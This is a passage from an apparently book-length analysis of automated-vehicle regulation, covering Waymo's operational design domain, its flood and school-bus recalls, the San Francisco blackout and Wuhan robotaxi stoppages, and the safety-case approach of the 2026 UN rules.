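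In the *New York Times* in 2025, a neurosurgeon compared automated driving's crash record to the results of a successful medical trial. Doctors stop a trial early when a treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving patients a placebo. A co-author of the forthcoming book *Driving Intelligence* argued instead that regulators would have halted a drug trial with this many deaths.

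The book's comparison to drug trials is poor, because trial monitors compare deaths among treated patients with deaths in the control group, and Waymo's cars do far better than human drivers, who are the control group here. The analogy works better for drug approval, since regulators approve one drug for stated uses, and that approval doesn't cover whatever changes the company may later make to the drug.

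RAND researchers went further in a later study, which Waymo cites. They compared releasing a system only slightly better than people with waiting years to perfect it, and found that early release could prevent more harm. Koopman and Widen reply that a modest improvement may not win public acceptance. They cite a 2018 survey study in which people might tolerate a system four or five times as safe as a human driver, but would broadly accept only one a hundred times as safe. Waymo's record falls between those figures. If people reject a system that would save lives, though, that is a reason to explain it better as well as to improve it.

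Empty miles make a robotaxi's safety benefit per trip smaller than its crash rate per mile suggests. If half of its miles are empty, as nearly half of Waymo's are in California, it drives two miles for every passenger mile. Its injury-crash rate is then about 1.34 per million passenger miles, which is still 64% below the human rate per vehicle mile. Private cars rarely travel without their owners, so this is the fairer comparison for someone who leaves their car at home. For someone who would have taken the train, the robotaxi may add risk. Waymo argues that total traffic would have to grow by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes. For trips that replace human driving, this understates the margin, since its cars would need to drive more than five miles for each human mile they replaced before crashes increased.

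The argument that delaying safer cars causes injuries is very strong against a ban on Waymo's whole service, but Koopman and Widen don't propose one. It is much weaker against an order to fix a particular fault, because most fixes don't take the cars off the road. It also depends on a crash record in the conditions at issue. Waymo has published no comparison with human drivers on freeways, so nobody outside the company can tell whether California's freeway ban is preventing injuries or causing them.

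## Where and under what conditions can the system drive?

California could close its freeways to Waymo without stopping the rest of the company's service because its permission was already divided into parts. A human licence limits the class of vehicle and may require glasses, but it leaves drivers to judge which roads and weather they can handle.

Permission for an automated driving system depends on its operational design domain (ODD), which the developer initially defines and must identify when it applies to the DMV. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) then decides whether the company may charge passengers, as CPUC (2026) explained in a letter about Waymo's latest expansion.

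The result is a limited claim that the system can drive on specified roads, at specified speeds and in specified weather, and won't try to drive under other conditions. Each part can be checked separately, and evidence against one part doesn't necessarily disprove the others.

### Waymo's domain, item by item

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), filed in August, describes the domain the DMV approved in November 2025. That domain is far broader than the one Waymo (2018) described when it received its first driverless testing permit.

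| | October 2018, testing | August 2026, public service |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Parts of five Silicon Valley towns, including Mountain View and Palo Alto | Mapped areas of Northern and Southern California |
| Road types | City streets, rural roads and highways | All, including freeways, parking lots and driveways |
| Speed limits | Up to 65 mph | All |
| Time of day | Day and night | Day and night |
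| Weather | Fog and light rain | Everything except widespread snow or ice on the road |

The area is the only item that still needs a map. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, the 2025 approval added places including San Diego and Sacramento. Before that, CBS News reported, Waymo could operate in Southern California mainly within Los Angeles city limits.

The entries for weather and speed are now so broad that they rule out very little. The system "tends to drive more slowly" as fog or rain gets worse, but no numerical limit on visibility or rainfall requires it to stop.

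Temporary conditions such as roadworks, floods or street closures come under the heading "dynamic operating parameters" rather than having their own entry in the description. These parameters let Waymo restrict some or all of its cars at certain times, near certain road features or in certain weather. A car that meets conditions outside the current parameters is designed to be able to reach a minimal risk condition.

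The DMV therefore approves an outer boundary for Waymo's cars, and Waymo sets an inner one that it can move without asking the DMV. This makes sense because Waymo has to react to storms within minutes, but it also means that the public document doesn't show where the cars will drive on a given day. Waymo tightened its weather limits after a flood in April 2026, yet the weather entry in its August filing is the same as in March 2025, and that entry arguably allowed driving on flooded streets all along.

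### What developers have to declare

Engineers have a more exact vocabulary for these conditions than Waymo's filing uses. In 2020 the British Standards Institution published PAS 1883, a specification for describing operational design domains, and the international standard ISO 34503 followed in 2023. Both sort the conditions under three headings. Scenery covers fixed features such as road types, junctions and bridges, and temporary ones such as roadworks. Environmental conditions include weather, smoke, dust, light and the quality of data connections. Dynamic elements are the surrounding traffic and the vehicle's own speed.

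The standards define categories of driving conditions and set numerical thresholds for some of them. Under PAS 1883, for example, rain becomes heavy at 7.6 mm an hour. If a developer excludes heavy rain, an outsider can check that claim with a rain gauge. The standards don't determine how much rain a system should handle.

The UN rules on automated driving, which governments adopted in June 2026, require a similar description. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, written about the draft, lists geographic limits, road characteristics, weather, lighting and other road users among the things a manufacturer must describe. But in session notes accompanying UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on safety cases and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. Officials therefore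 may not have tested the system at the edge of its domain.

EU law requires more useful information. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a manufacturer seeking type approval for a fully automated vehicle must declare the domain and its boundary conditions, and explain how the design keeps the vehicle safe in conditions that would exceed the domain. The regulation, as adopted, covers only automated parking and vehicles operating in predefined areas or on predefined routes, so manufacturers must define their domains within those limits.

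### Water on the road

An automated car can easily stay within its mapped area because it can track its position and plan a route inside the boundary. Weather limits are harder to respect because conditions can change during a trip. For example, a road on the route can flood after the car has set out.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. It slowed down but kept going, and the flood washed it into Salado Creek (Navarro and Clayton, 2026, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*). Nobody was hurt. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect is that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable.

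Slowing down is the right response to most water on a road. If a fleet encounters 1,000 harmless puddles for every impassable flood, and its software mistakes 2% of the puddles for floods, the cars will make 20 needless stops for each necessary one. Each needless stop on a fast road risks a rear-end crash.

Higher speed also leaves less time to decide. A car braking at a moderate 3 m/s² needs about 53 metres to stop from 40 mph, compared with 21 metres from 25 mph, so the software has to tell a puddle from a flood more than twice as far away. The car's sensors detect the water's surface, but the danger depends on its depth. The US National Weather Service warns that a foot of fast-moving water can carry away a small car. With a detailed map, software could in principle estimate depth by comparing the height of the water with the stored height of the road, but waves, spray and reflections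 make this harder.

According to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from flooded roads by tightening its weather limits and updating its maps. All 3,791 affected cars had this interim remedy by 20 April, but a permanent fix was still in development in May.

A month later, the interim remedy failed in Atlanta. During storms on 20 May, an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road, and the company suspended service in five cities, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the streets had flooded before the official warning went out, and that such alerts are only one of the inputs it uses to monitor the weather. The company did not answer the newspaper's question about floods with other causes, such as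 a burst water main, which weather limits would not address.

### When stopping is the wrong move

A passenger in Atlanta told the same newspaper that her robotaxi first got stuck while trying to pull over for safety, because the church parking lot it chose was also flooded. The car did roughly what a minimal risk condition calls for. EU law defines that condition as a "stable and stopped state" that reduces the risk of a crash, and a car stopped in rising water meets the definition as long as it isn't floating.

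Stopping works when the danger comes from the car's own movement. If the danger is approaching, as with floodwater, a wildfire or a train, the car has to keep moving. A stopped car can also endanger others. When heavy rain flooded San Francisco on 18 November, one Waymo blocked traffic at a flooded intersection and another was disabled elsewhere, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Waymo had tracked the storm and cut its fleet in advance, but it did not pause the service until about 11 a.m., when cars were already in the water.

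The EU regulation makes some allowance for stopping in a bad place. After an emergency stop, a person on board or at a remote desk may ask the system to move to a better spot nearby at no more than 6 km/h. At that speed the vehicle covers 100 metres in a minute, which is fast enough to clear a junction but may be too slow to escape a flood.

A system is safer if it leaves the road before conditions reach its limits. If it can just cope with 30 mm of standing water, it should head for higher ground well before the water is that deep, and an operator that expects a storm at noon should have its cars parked by eleven. The drawback is that the cars become unavailable just when people on foot most want a ride. A human taxi driver might keep working in the same storm, though floods also sweep some human drivers into creeks.

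### Boundaries that don't work

The limits of a system's driving domain have to be ones that the car or its operators can detect, with some margin. Suppose a developer excludes rain above 7.6 mm an hour. Weather stations measure that rate at fixed points, and a car between two stations may be in a downpour that neither records. If the car's own sensors can't measure the rain, the limit is precise but useless on the road. Waymo's exclusion of "widespread" snow or ice is vague, and a single patch of invisible ice can be enough to cause a crash.

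A developer might also draw the boundary to excuse failures, for example by claiming after a crash in the rain that rain was outside the domain. EU law leaves some room for this because whether a risk is unreasonable depends on a comparison with human driving in similar situations within the domain, so a narrower domain makes the standard easier to meet. The main safeguard is the duty to explain how the vehicle copes outside the domain, and it deserves as much scrutiny as the domain itself. A developer should not be excused because its car was outside the domain if the car drove there on its own.

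American recall law rules out part of this excuse. In the San Antonio recall, the failure to stop counted as a safety defect regardless of what the permit allowed. Waymo would have had trouble making the excuse anyway, because it had said its domain included nearly all weather.

A system might be unable to cope with some events even when every listed condition is within limits. For example, during an evacuation on a clear afternoon, police might send traffic down both sides of a mapped city street.

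During an emergency, California officials can now change where automated vehicles may drive by declaring a temporary "do not enter" zone. Any automated vehicles inside must leave, according to Sierra Daily News. The manufacturer has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, as California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports, and it can lose part or all of its permit for a violation. The rule works well for empty cars that get in the way of fire engines, but less well for a resident without a car who hoped to escape in a robotaxi.

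### Tesla's Autosteer and the freeway ban

The longest-running enforcement case concerns driver assistance. Tesla designed Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of Autopilot, for highways with on-ramps and no cross traffic, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere, as George McGee did in Key Largo. After a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash in Florida, the NTSB recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. This was technically possible. Ford's BlueCruise, for example, works hands-free only on highways that Ford has approved.

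Tesla let drivers decide where to use Autosteer. In December 2023, after a NHTSA investigation lasting more than two years, it recalled about two million cars. The software update added warnings and extra checks for drivers who used Autosteer off those highways, but still let them use it there. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because updated cars were still crashing. The agency had taken a real step by treating misuse outside the domain as a product defect, but it accepted a remedy that didn't prevent that misuse.

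California's order against Waymo was much blunter, although freeways were inside the approved domain. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo paused freeway rides in May and in June disclosed more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed work zones. After it resumed service, three of its cars drove into an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. Six days later the DMV removed freeways from Waymo's permit. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

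The DMV's objection was to how the cars handled roadworks and emergency scenes, but its ban covers every freeway at every hour. A permit for "freeways without closures" would have relied on the cars to detect closures, which they had failed to do. Freeways are marked on the map, so a car can stay off them without recognising traffic cones. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return to freeways. Until then, Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained person in the car.

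### The case for starting small

Despite these failures, regulators need not wait for a system that can drive anywhere. A narrow domain makes early deployment defensible because it reduces what the developer has to prove. Suppose a town has 1,000 junctions and a company runs 20 test cars that each pass through 200 junctions a day. The cars visit each junction four times a day on average. With 100 times as many junctions, the same cars would visit each one about every 25 days, and an unusual junction could go unnoticed for months.

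Waymo made a version of this argument in 2018. It knew its first area well because its headquarters were there, and it promised to notify each new community and apply to the DMV before expanding. Its California DMV permit for commercial service later covered parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, at up to 65 mph, in rain and light fog, and each step in the expansion produced evidence for the next.

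The argument is good as long as the boundary is real and each expansion has its own evidence. It is weaker for a domain that includes every road type, every speed limit and nearly all weather. A developer with such a domain is claiming something close to what a human licence assumes, and where and when the system drives is now limited mostly by the company's private operating limits instead of the public boundary.

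## How do automated systems fail differently from people?

Both automated systems and people can fail in many ways, even on a clear day well inside the system's domain. In recent years about three in ten American road deaths have involved a drunk driver, and about as many have involved speeding. Fatigue and phone use also contribute. These human failures are mostly individual, because one driver's drinking does not impair the driver in the next car, and people who drive badly on the same night do so in different places and at different times. Sometimes, though, outside conditions affect many drivers at once, as in a pile-up on black ice.

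Cars that run the same software don't have this independence, and Waymo's trouble with school buses is the best-documented example.

### The school-bus fault

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for one while children were getting off, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

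Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking "priority vehicles" such as buses. On 20 August 2025, the company released a version that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. Using those predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

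Engineers call this a regression, meaning that a change to one part of a program breaks something that used to work. The priority feature had not caused this problem under the old prediction method. Waymo did not deploy the new version widely until mid-September, and the first known incident came about a week later. A small initial release reveals such a fault only if the first cars encounter the situation that triggers it.

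All 3,067 cars with the new software version had the fault. If each car met a stopped school bus once a week and passed it illegally 1% of the time, the fleet would make about 31 illegal passes every week. A person with the same error rate would make one about every 100 school weeks, or nearly three years, and nobody would see a pattern.

Waymo's engineers found a fault in October, when they looked into a rise in such incidents. On 30 October a company committee decided not to wait for the next regular release, and Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. By then police had issued 12 citations that the company linked to the fault, but no car had hit anyone.

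### Did the repair work?

By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 illegal school bus passes by Waymo cars. The district's lawyer, quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, wrote that five of them happened after Waymo sent a letter on 5 November offering reassurance about its software updates. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. Waymo declined because it believed the fix was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By late January the district's count had reached 23, Education Week (2026) reported.

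On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem adequately, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

This may not be as bad as it sounds. The faulty version was on the road for less than three months, while the period after the repair could be almost a year, so most of the incidents could fall in the later period even if the rate had dropped a long way. Outsiders can't work out the rate because, as Bot Mutiny notes, NHTSA's summary marks the total as confidential. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a citation requires somebody to see the car and report it, and schools close for the summer.

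At least one later incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on 12 January 2026, two months after the update. Four other vehicles then drove past the bus, a remote assistant in Michigan wrongly told the Waymo that the bus's signals were inactive, and the Waymo went too, followed by the car behind it. So the software apparently did what the repair was meant to make it do, but the car still broke the law.

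Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to stand down when it has proof that its cars are breaking a traffic rule. Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars during school hours instead of withdrawing them. The five other drivers in Austin give some reason to doubt that standing down would help, because the people who replace the robotaxis may pass buses too. Waymo's safety board considered how often humans pass illegally before it decided on the recall, but the recall report gives no figures. Without them, pausing for a few hours on school days until the repair was shown to work looks like the better choice, because Waymo would have lost some fares, whereas illegally passing a school bus could kill a child.

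### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. Cars waited in the road for answers, and Waymo eventually suspended the service.

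City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Other accounts describe more than 1,500 stalled cars, but the number of cars may be lower because one car could stop several times. People had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand. The county transport authority, SFCTA, reported that stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

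The city's emergency director testified at a hearing in March that its dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco. One of her staff spent 53 minutes on hold.

Remote help can run out quickly when many cars need it at once. Suppose that each car in a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 needs a three-minute call once every 100 hours. The fleet makes ten calls an hour, which take 30 minutes of staff time, so one assistant would be busy half the time on average. If a blackout makes every car call once every ten minutes, the fleet makes 6,000 calls an hour and needs at least 300 assistants.

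Now suppose the company has only 70 assistants. They can finish about 23 calls a minute, so they need 43 minutes to help all 1,000 cars once. In each 43-minute cycle, a car drives for seven minutes, gets help for three and waits for the other 33. At any moment, about three-quarters of the fleet is waiting, much of it in traffic.

Doubling the staff to 140 would still leave each car waiting 11 minutes per call. If the software answered nine out of ten questions by itself, 30 assistants would be enough. Waymo mostly chose the second approach. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the blackout, it began giving all its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". But a car that asks less often also gets fewer chances to have a mistake corrected. The 7,000 crossings are reassuring on this point,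 though assistants had checked some of them.

The order in which assistants help cars also matters. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points to images from that night in which robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. Freeing the fourth car in a line doesn't help until the first three have been freed. He suspects that companies' systems for sorting requests for help are inadequate, and that delays can spiral as a result.

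In December 2024 a federal advisory committee had warned of almost exactly this. Smith quotes its concern that driverless vehicles would fail at dead traffic signals and make "unexpected stops in hazardous locations" when a power cut slowed their communications with human advisers. The committee, which the government has since disbanded, also recommended planning for such emergencies.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problems during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is useful because an engineer who tested one car at one dark signal would have found nothing wrong. But the company designed the software to make cars ask for help, and it knew how many assistants it had.

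Waymo's cars jammed again on 4 July 2026, this time because of a crowd. More than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Others stopped in travel lanes and trapped the city's shuttle buses. Sam Gebler, who heads the local firefighters' union, said the cars travel in long lines, so one confused car at the front can leave all those behind it stuck.

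### The stoppage in Wuhan

At about 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began to get reports of Apollo Go robotaxis stopping in the road. A preliminary investigation found that more than 100 had stopped, according to AP (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police said nobody was hurt.

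凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese report written 100 days later, says that 80 to 100 cars stopped, leading to several rear-end crashes. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, and the car's SOS button brought no effective help. The report attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud computers. The cars were programmed to stop where they were if this happened. The police said only that the system had malfunctioned, and in September FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) noted that Baidu still had not disclosed the cause or the repair.

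If the Chinese report is right, the cars in Wuhan stopped because they lost contact with computers, while those in San Francisco stopped because people answered too slowly. In either city, one stopped car would have been tolerable because drivers can get round it, but a hundred stopped cars can close a ring road.

A minimal risk condition is usually defined for one vehicle at a time. Smith has spent four years urging SAE to set a minimum standard for the condition. He argues that a robotaxi's system might belong at Level 3 instead of Level 4 if the vehicle pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help when a human driver would not. This is awkward for the industry because a Level 4 system is supposed to provide its own fallback.

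Chinese officials suspended Apollo Go in Wuhan and stopped issuing new licences nationwide, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. Companies could not add robotaxis, start pilot projects or enter more cities (The Standard, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*). In July, San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reported that authorisations had resumed. In August, Apollo Go cars reappeared in Wuhan's outer districts, where traffic is lighter.

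The more lasting response may be a mandatory national standard, which its drafters completed in June. Under the draft, an automated system must be able to act sensibly by itself when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. This is better than requiring more remote staff, because extra staff would not have helped a car that couldn't reach them.

### What drivers understand without training

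A Waymo ran over and killed a neighbourhood cat in San Francisco in 2025, and another Waymo later fatally injured a dog. Smith had assumed that, after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023, every company would find a way for its cars to see and hear what was underneath them. He warned senators that the next victims could be children.

Human drivers can't see under their cars either, and they also kill pets. But a person who has seen a cat walk under the bumper knows it is probably still there, and a shout from the pavement will usually make a driver wait. An automated car needs a sensor that covers the space under it or software that remembers what went there.

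Drivers need more of this kind of understanding at emergency scenes. By August 2023 the San Francisco Fire Department had logged about 50 written reports of driverless cars interfering with its work that year, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). Cars had blocked fire engines and station entrances, driven into operations, and hit or nearly hit people or equipment. Human drivers get in the way too, but the department's count doesn't include them, so it can't show which is worse per mile. A firefighter can, however, direct a human driver by banging on the window and pointing, which isn't possible when the car has no driver.

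Problems at emergency scenes have persisted through several years of software updates. On 1 March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). In November the company recalled its fleet, partly because cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Engineers could trace the school-bus fault to one interaction between two features, but a fire crew may park, run hoses and wave at traffic differently every time, so a repair based on one scene may not help at the next.

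### Recalls that come after the repair

In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer writes to owners and asks them to bring their cars in, and some never do. Waymo owns its cars, so it had no other owners to notify in the school-bus recall, and it had finished updating the cars 23 days before it filed the recall on 10 December 2025.

The filing was still useful because it put the cause on the public record, where other developers could check their own software for a similar conflict, and gave NHTSA a stated remedy to hold Waymo to. The recall query opened in 2026 depends on that remedy. But the process would be much more useful if companies had to publish how often the fault occurred before and after the repair, for example as illegal passes per 1,000 encounters with stopped buses. A raw count could rise because the repair failed or because the fleet was driving more.

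### Limits on fleet size

A smaller fleet can't cause as large a stoppage. China's licence freeze worked partly as a limit on fleet size. Hector Castellanos, an Uber and Lyft driver, told Axios in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) that self-driving cars should make up at most 5% of California's ride-hailing vehicles. A cap would also help protect his job, but that doesn't make the idea wrong.

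A statewide percentage cap would not prevent most of the trouble in San Francisco, where about 30 cars blocked the parking area on 4 July. It would also keep safe cars off roads where they cause no problem. A limit on how many cars a company may run in one district would fit the danger better, especially if it depended on how many the company could help or tow at once. In the blackout example, 70 assistants could keep up with about 233 cars. If the company cut its cars' need for help by 90%, the same assistants could keep up with 2,333, so a company could qualify to run more cars by improving its software as well as by adding staff.

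Regulators would need information that companies now do not disclose. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when the company would be able to respond faster.

### Drills and manual controls

The blackout affected part of one city. An earthquake could cut power, phone service and roads across a region at once, which Smith thinks would be many orders of magnitude worse. Koopman told Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not respond by demanding some proof that companies could handle one.

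A drill could supply some of that proof. Officials could have a company cut the data connection to a group of cars on closed roads and flood its remote staff with simulated requests, while the fire department's dispatchers call the hotline. Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies to connect emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds, and a drill like this would test that rule better than a call on a quiet afternoon.

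Mayor Daniel Lurie wants companies to prove before deployment that they can cope with big crowds and changing traffic patterns, but state agencies make that decision. The city's transport authority is using a federal grant to work with neighbouring Contra Costa County on shared emergency protocols and plans.

When the hotline and remote staff fail, emergency crews have to move the car themselves. Patrick Rabbitt, the San Francisco Fire Department's deputy chief of operations, said at the hearing that firefighters can't always reach Waymo and that its remote operators sometimes can't move the vehicle. Waymo said that emergency workers moved two cars by hand during the blackout. City officials and Waymo agree that this is not emergency workers' job. Leaving it to Waymo is reasonable in an ordinary breakdown, but not when a robotaxi is blocking an ambulance and there is no time to wait for a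 tow truck.

The blackout strengthens Smith's case for manual controls that emergency crews can use, since a steering control on the car itself works without a phone network. The controls would have to be much the same on every make, because crews don't have time to look up instructions, and NHTSA already keeps 636 emergency guides for electric vehicles. They would also need a lock that thieves can't easily open, and a special key for fire crews might be enough.

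### One repair for every car

Waymo updated its whole affected fleet within 56 days of the first known school-bus incident, but nobody can correct all human drivers that way. American school transport officials estimate that drivers illegally pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times a year, despite decades of fines and publicity. A ticket may correct one driver, but new drivers start every year and some will make the same mistake.

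This advantage is large when the cause of a fault is known, and it grows with the fleet because engineers only have to fix the fault once. It is smaller when they understand only part of the problem. Waymo's first remedy for flooded roads reached every car and still failed in Atlanta a month later. Later updates can also undo a repair, so it makes sense for developers to turn every past failure into a test that each new version has to pass.

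Automated cars also leave better evidence of their failures. Waymo identified its first school-bus incident through its own monitoring, without a citation, whereas a driver looking at a phone may pass a stop arm and never know the bus was there.

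## What must a developer prove before and after its vehicles go on the road?

A developer can fix every past failure and test for it, yet not have looked hard enough for mistakes its system hasn't made yet. To check whether it has, California and the newest UN rules require a safety case.

British regulators have long used safety cases in other industries. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required a safety case for every offshore installation. The company knows its own system best, so it has to explain why the system is safe, and officials look for flaws in the explanation. Test reports alone aren't enough. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle-engineering company, says that a safety case also needs a "safety argument", which explains why the evidence as a whole is complete enough to support the claim that the system is safe.

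### A small safety case

Suppose a company wants to run an automated shuttle at up to 12 mph on a loop between a railway station and a hospital. Its overall claim is that the shuttle is acceptably safe there. That claim is too broad to check directly, so the company divides it into smaller ones, such as that the shuttle will stop in time if a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car.

The argument for this claim is based on stopping distance. The shuttle starts braking within half a second of a person coming into view and slows at 3 m/s², so from 12 mph it stops in about 7.5 metres. Parking restrictions on the loop mean that no parked car can hide a pedestrian who is less than 9 metres ahead, which leaves a margin of about 1.5 metres.

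The evidence consists of brake measurements, a survey of the loop and 600 runs on a test track in which a dummy stepped out. The shuttle never reacted late in those runs, so the company can be 95% confident that it reacts late less than about 0.5% of the time in conditions like those on the track.

An assessor then looks for doubts that could defeat the argument. Safety engineers call these defeaters.

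| Doubt | Why it matters | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| The dummy was always adult-sized | The shuttle may react later to a child or a wheelchair user | Repeat the runs with other dummies |
| The road may be wet | At 2 m/s², the shuttle needs about 9.9 metres to stop | Limit it to 10 mph in the wet, so that it stops in about 7.2 metres |
| A delivery van may park illegally | It could hide a pedestrian who is less than 9 metres ahead | Slow down whenever the view is shorter, and count how often this happens |
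| The software has changed since the runs | The evidence comes from a different version | Rerun the tests that the change could affect |

The original claim fails on wet roads because the shuttle needs more room than it has, so the company has to change either the shuttle or the claim. Illegal parking is harder to settle because no test before launch can show how often delivery drivers will ignore the signs. The company has to keep counting violations after the service starts.

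HORIBA MIRA proposes that the manufacturer and the operator each submit a safety case report, one for the system and one for the deployment. The braking figures would go in the manufacturer's report, and the information about parked vans would go in the operator's. This division is sensible because a manufacturer that sells the same shuttle to ten cities can't know how people park in each of them.

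### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulation adopted two sets of rules built around this method. Both cover systems from Level 3 upward and have largely the same technical content, but their legal effect differs. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU and Japan. It will bind the countries that apply it, and they will recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes such regulations as non-binding templates, which each country must decide whether and how to implement.

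A treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object to the binding regulation, Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will enter into force at the end of January 2027, so no authority can grant an approval under it yet. Early reports, such as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, wrongly predicted that it would take effect in about a month. The global regulation needed only the forum's vote to be established, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains. Each country then starts its own process for adopting some or all of it.

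Under both texts, a manufacturer has to:

- run a safety management system that outsiders audit
- show that its test methods, including its simulators, give credible results
- submit a safety case
- monitor its vehicles in use and report problems to the authorities
- equip each vehicle to record what the automated system did

Vehicles must also support remote termination, which disables the automated system from a distance, and must prevent its reactivation until it is reauthorised (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). The rules assume that a car's software does not change its own driving by learning on the road. If it did, a car approved in March could drive differently by April without any update.

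The UN working party behind the rules has also written guidance to help manufacturers and authorities interpret them consistently. It submitted the guidance on 13 November, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules. The guidance cannot add obligations.

### Auditing the company

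A safety case can be sound when the company submits it and out of date a year later. The safety management system is supposed to prevent this. In the shuttle example, the company would use it to name the person who reads the weekly count of badly parked vans, set a limit for that count, and give somebody the power to stop the service. Before the crash in Tempe, Uber had cameras recording its safety drivers but rarely looked at the footage, which is the sort of failure an audit should find.

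Under the rules, auditors look at how the company manages risk, trains its staff and controls safety work done by suppliers. Checking the paperwork is easier than checking whether people take it seriously. In July 2026, drafters considered deleting a sentence from the guidance that expected companies to develop their staff's competence through structured training. The proposed replacement, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, focuses on whether the company has training plans and maintains them, which an auditor could confirm quickly without learning much about the staff.

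The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, told NHTSA that rules about a company's internal processes cannot set a minimum level of safety. It is right that a well-organised company can still build a bad shuttle, so the safety case has to show that the shuttle brakes in time. The audit has a different purpose, which is to show that somebody will notice when the brakes get worse.

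### How assessors check the argument

Assessors also have to decide whether they can trust the company's tests. The rules combine simulation, track tests and road tests because each has a different weakness. Simulation can cover an enormous number of situations, but the simulated vehicle may not behave like the real one. Track tests use the real vehicle but cover only a small number of staged situations. Road tests include situations nobody thought to stage, but dangerous events are rare.

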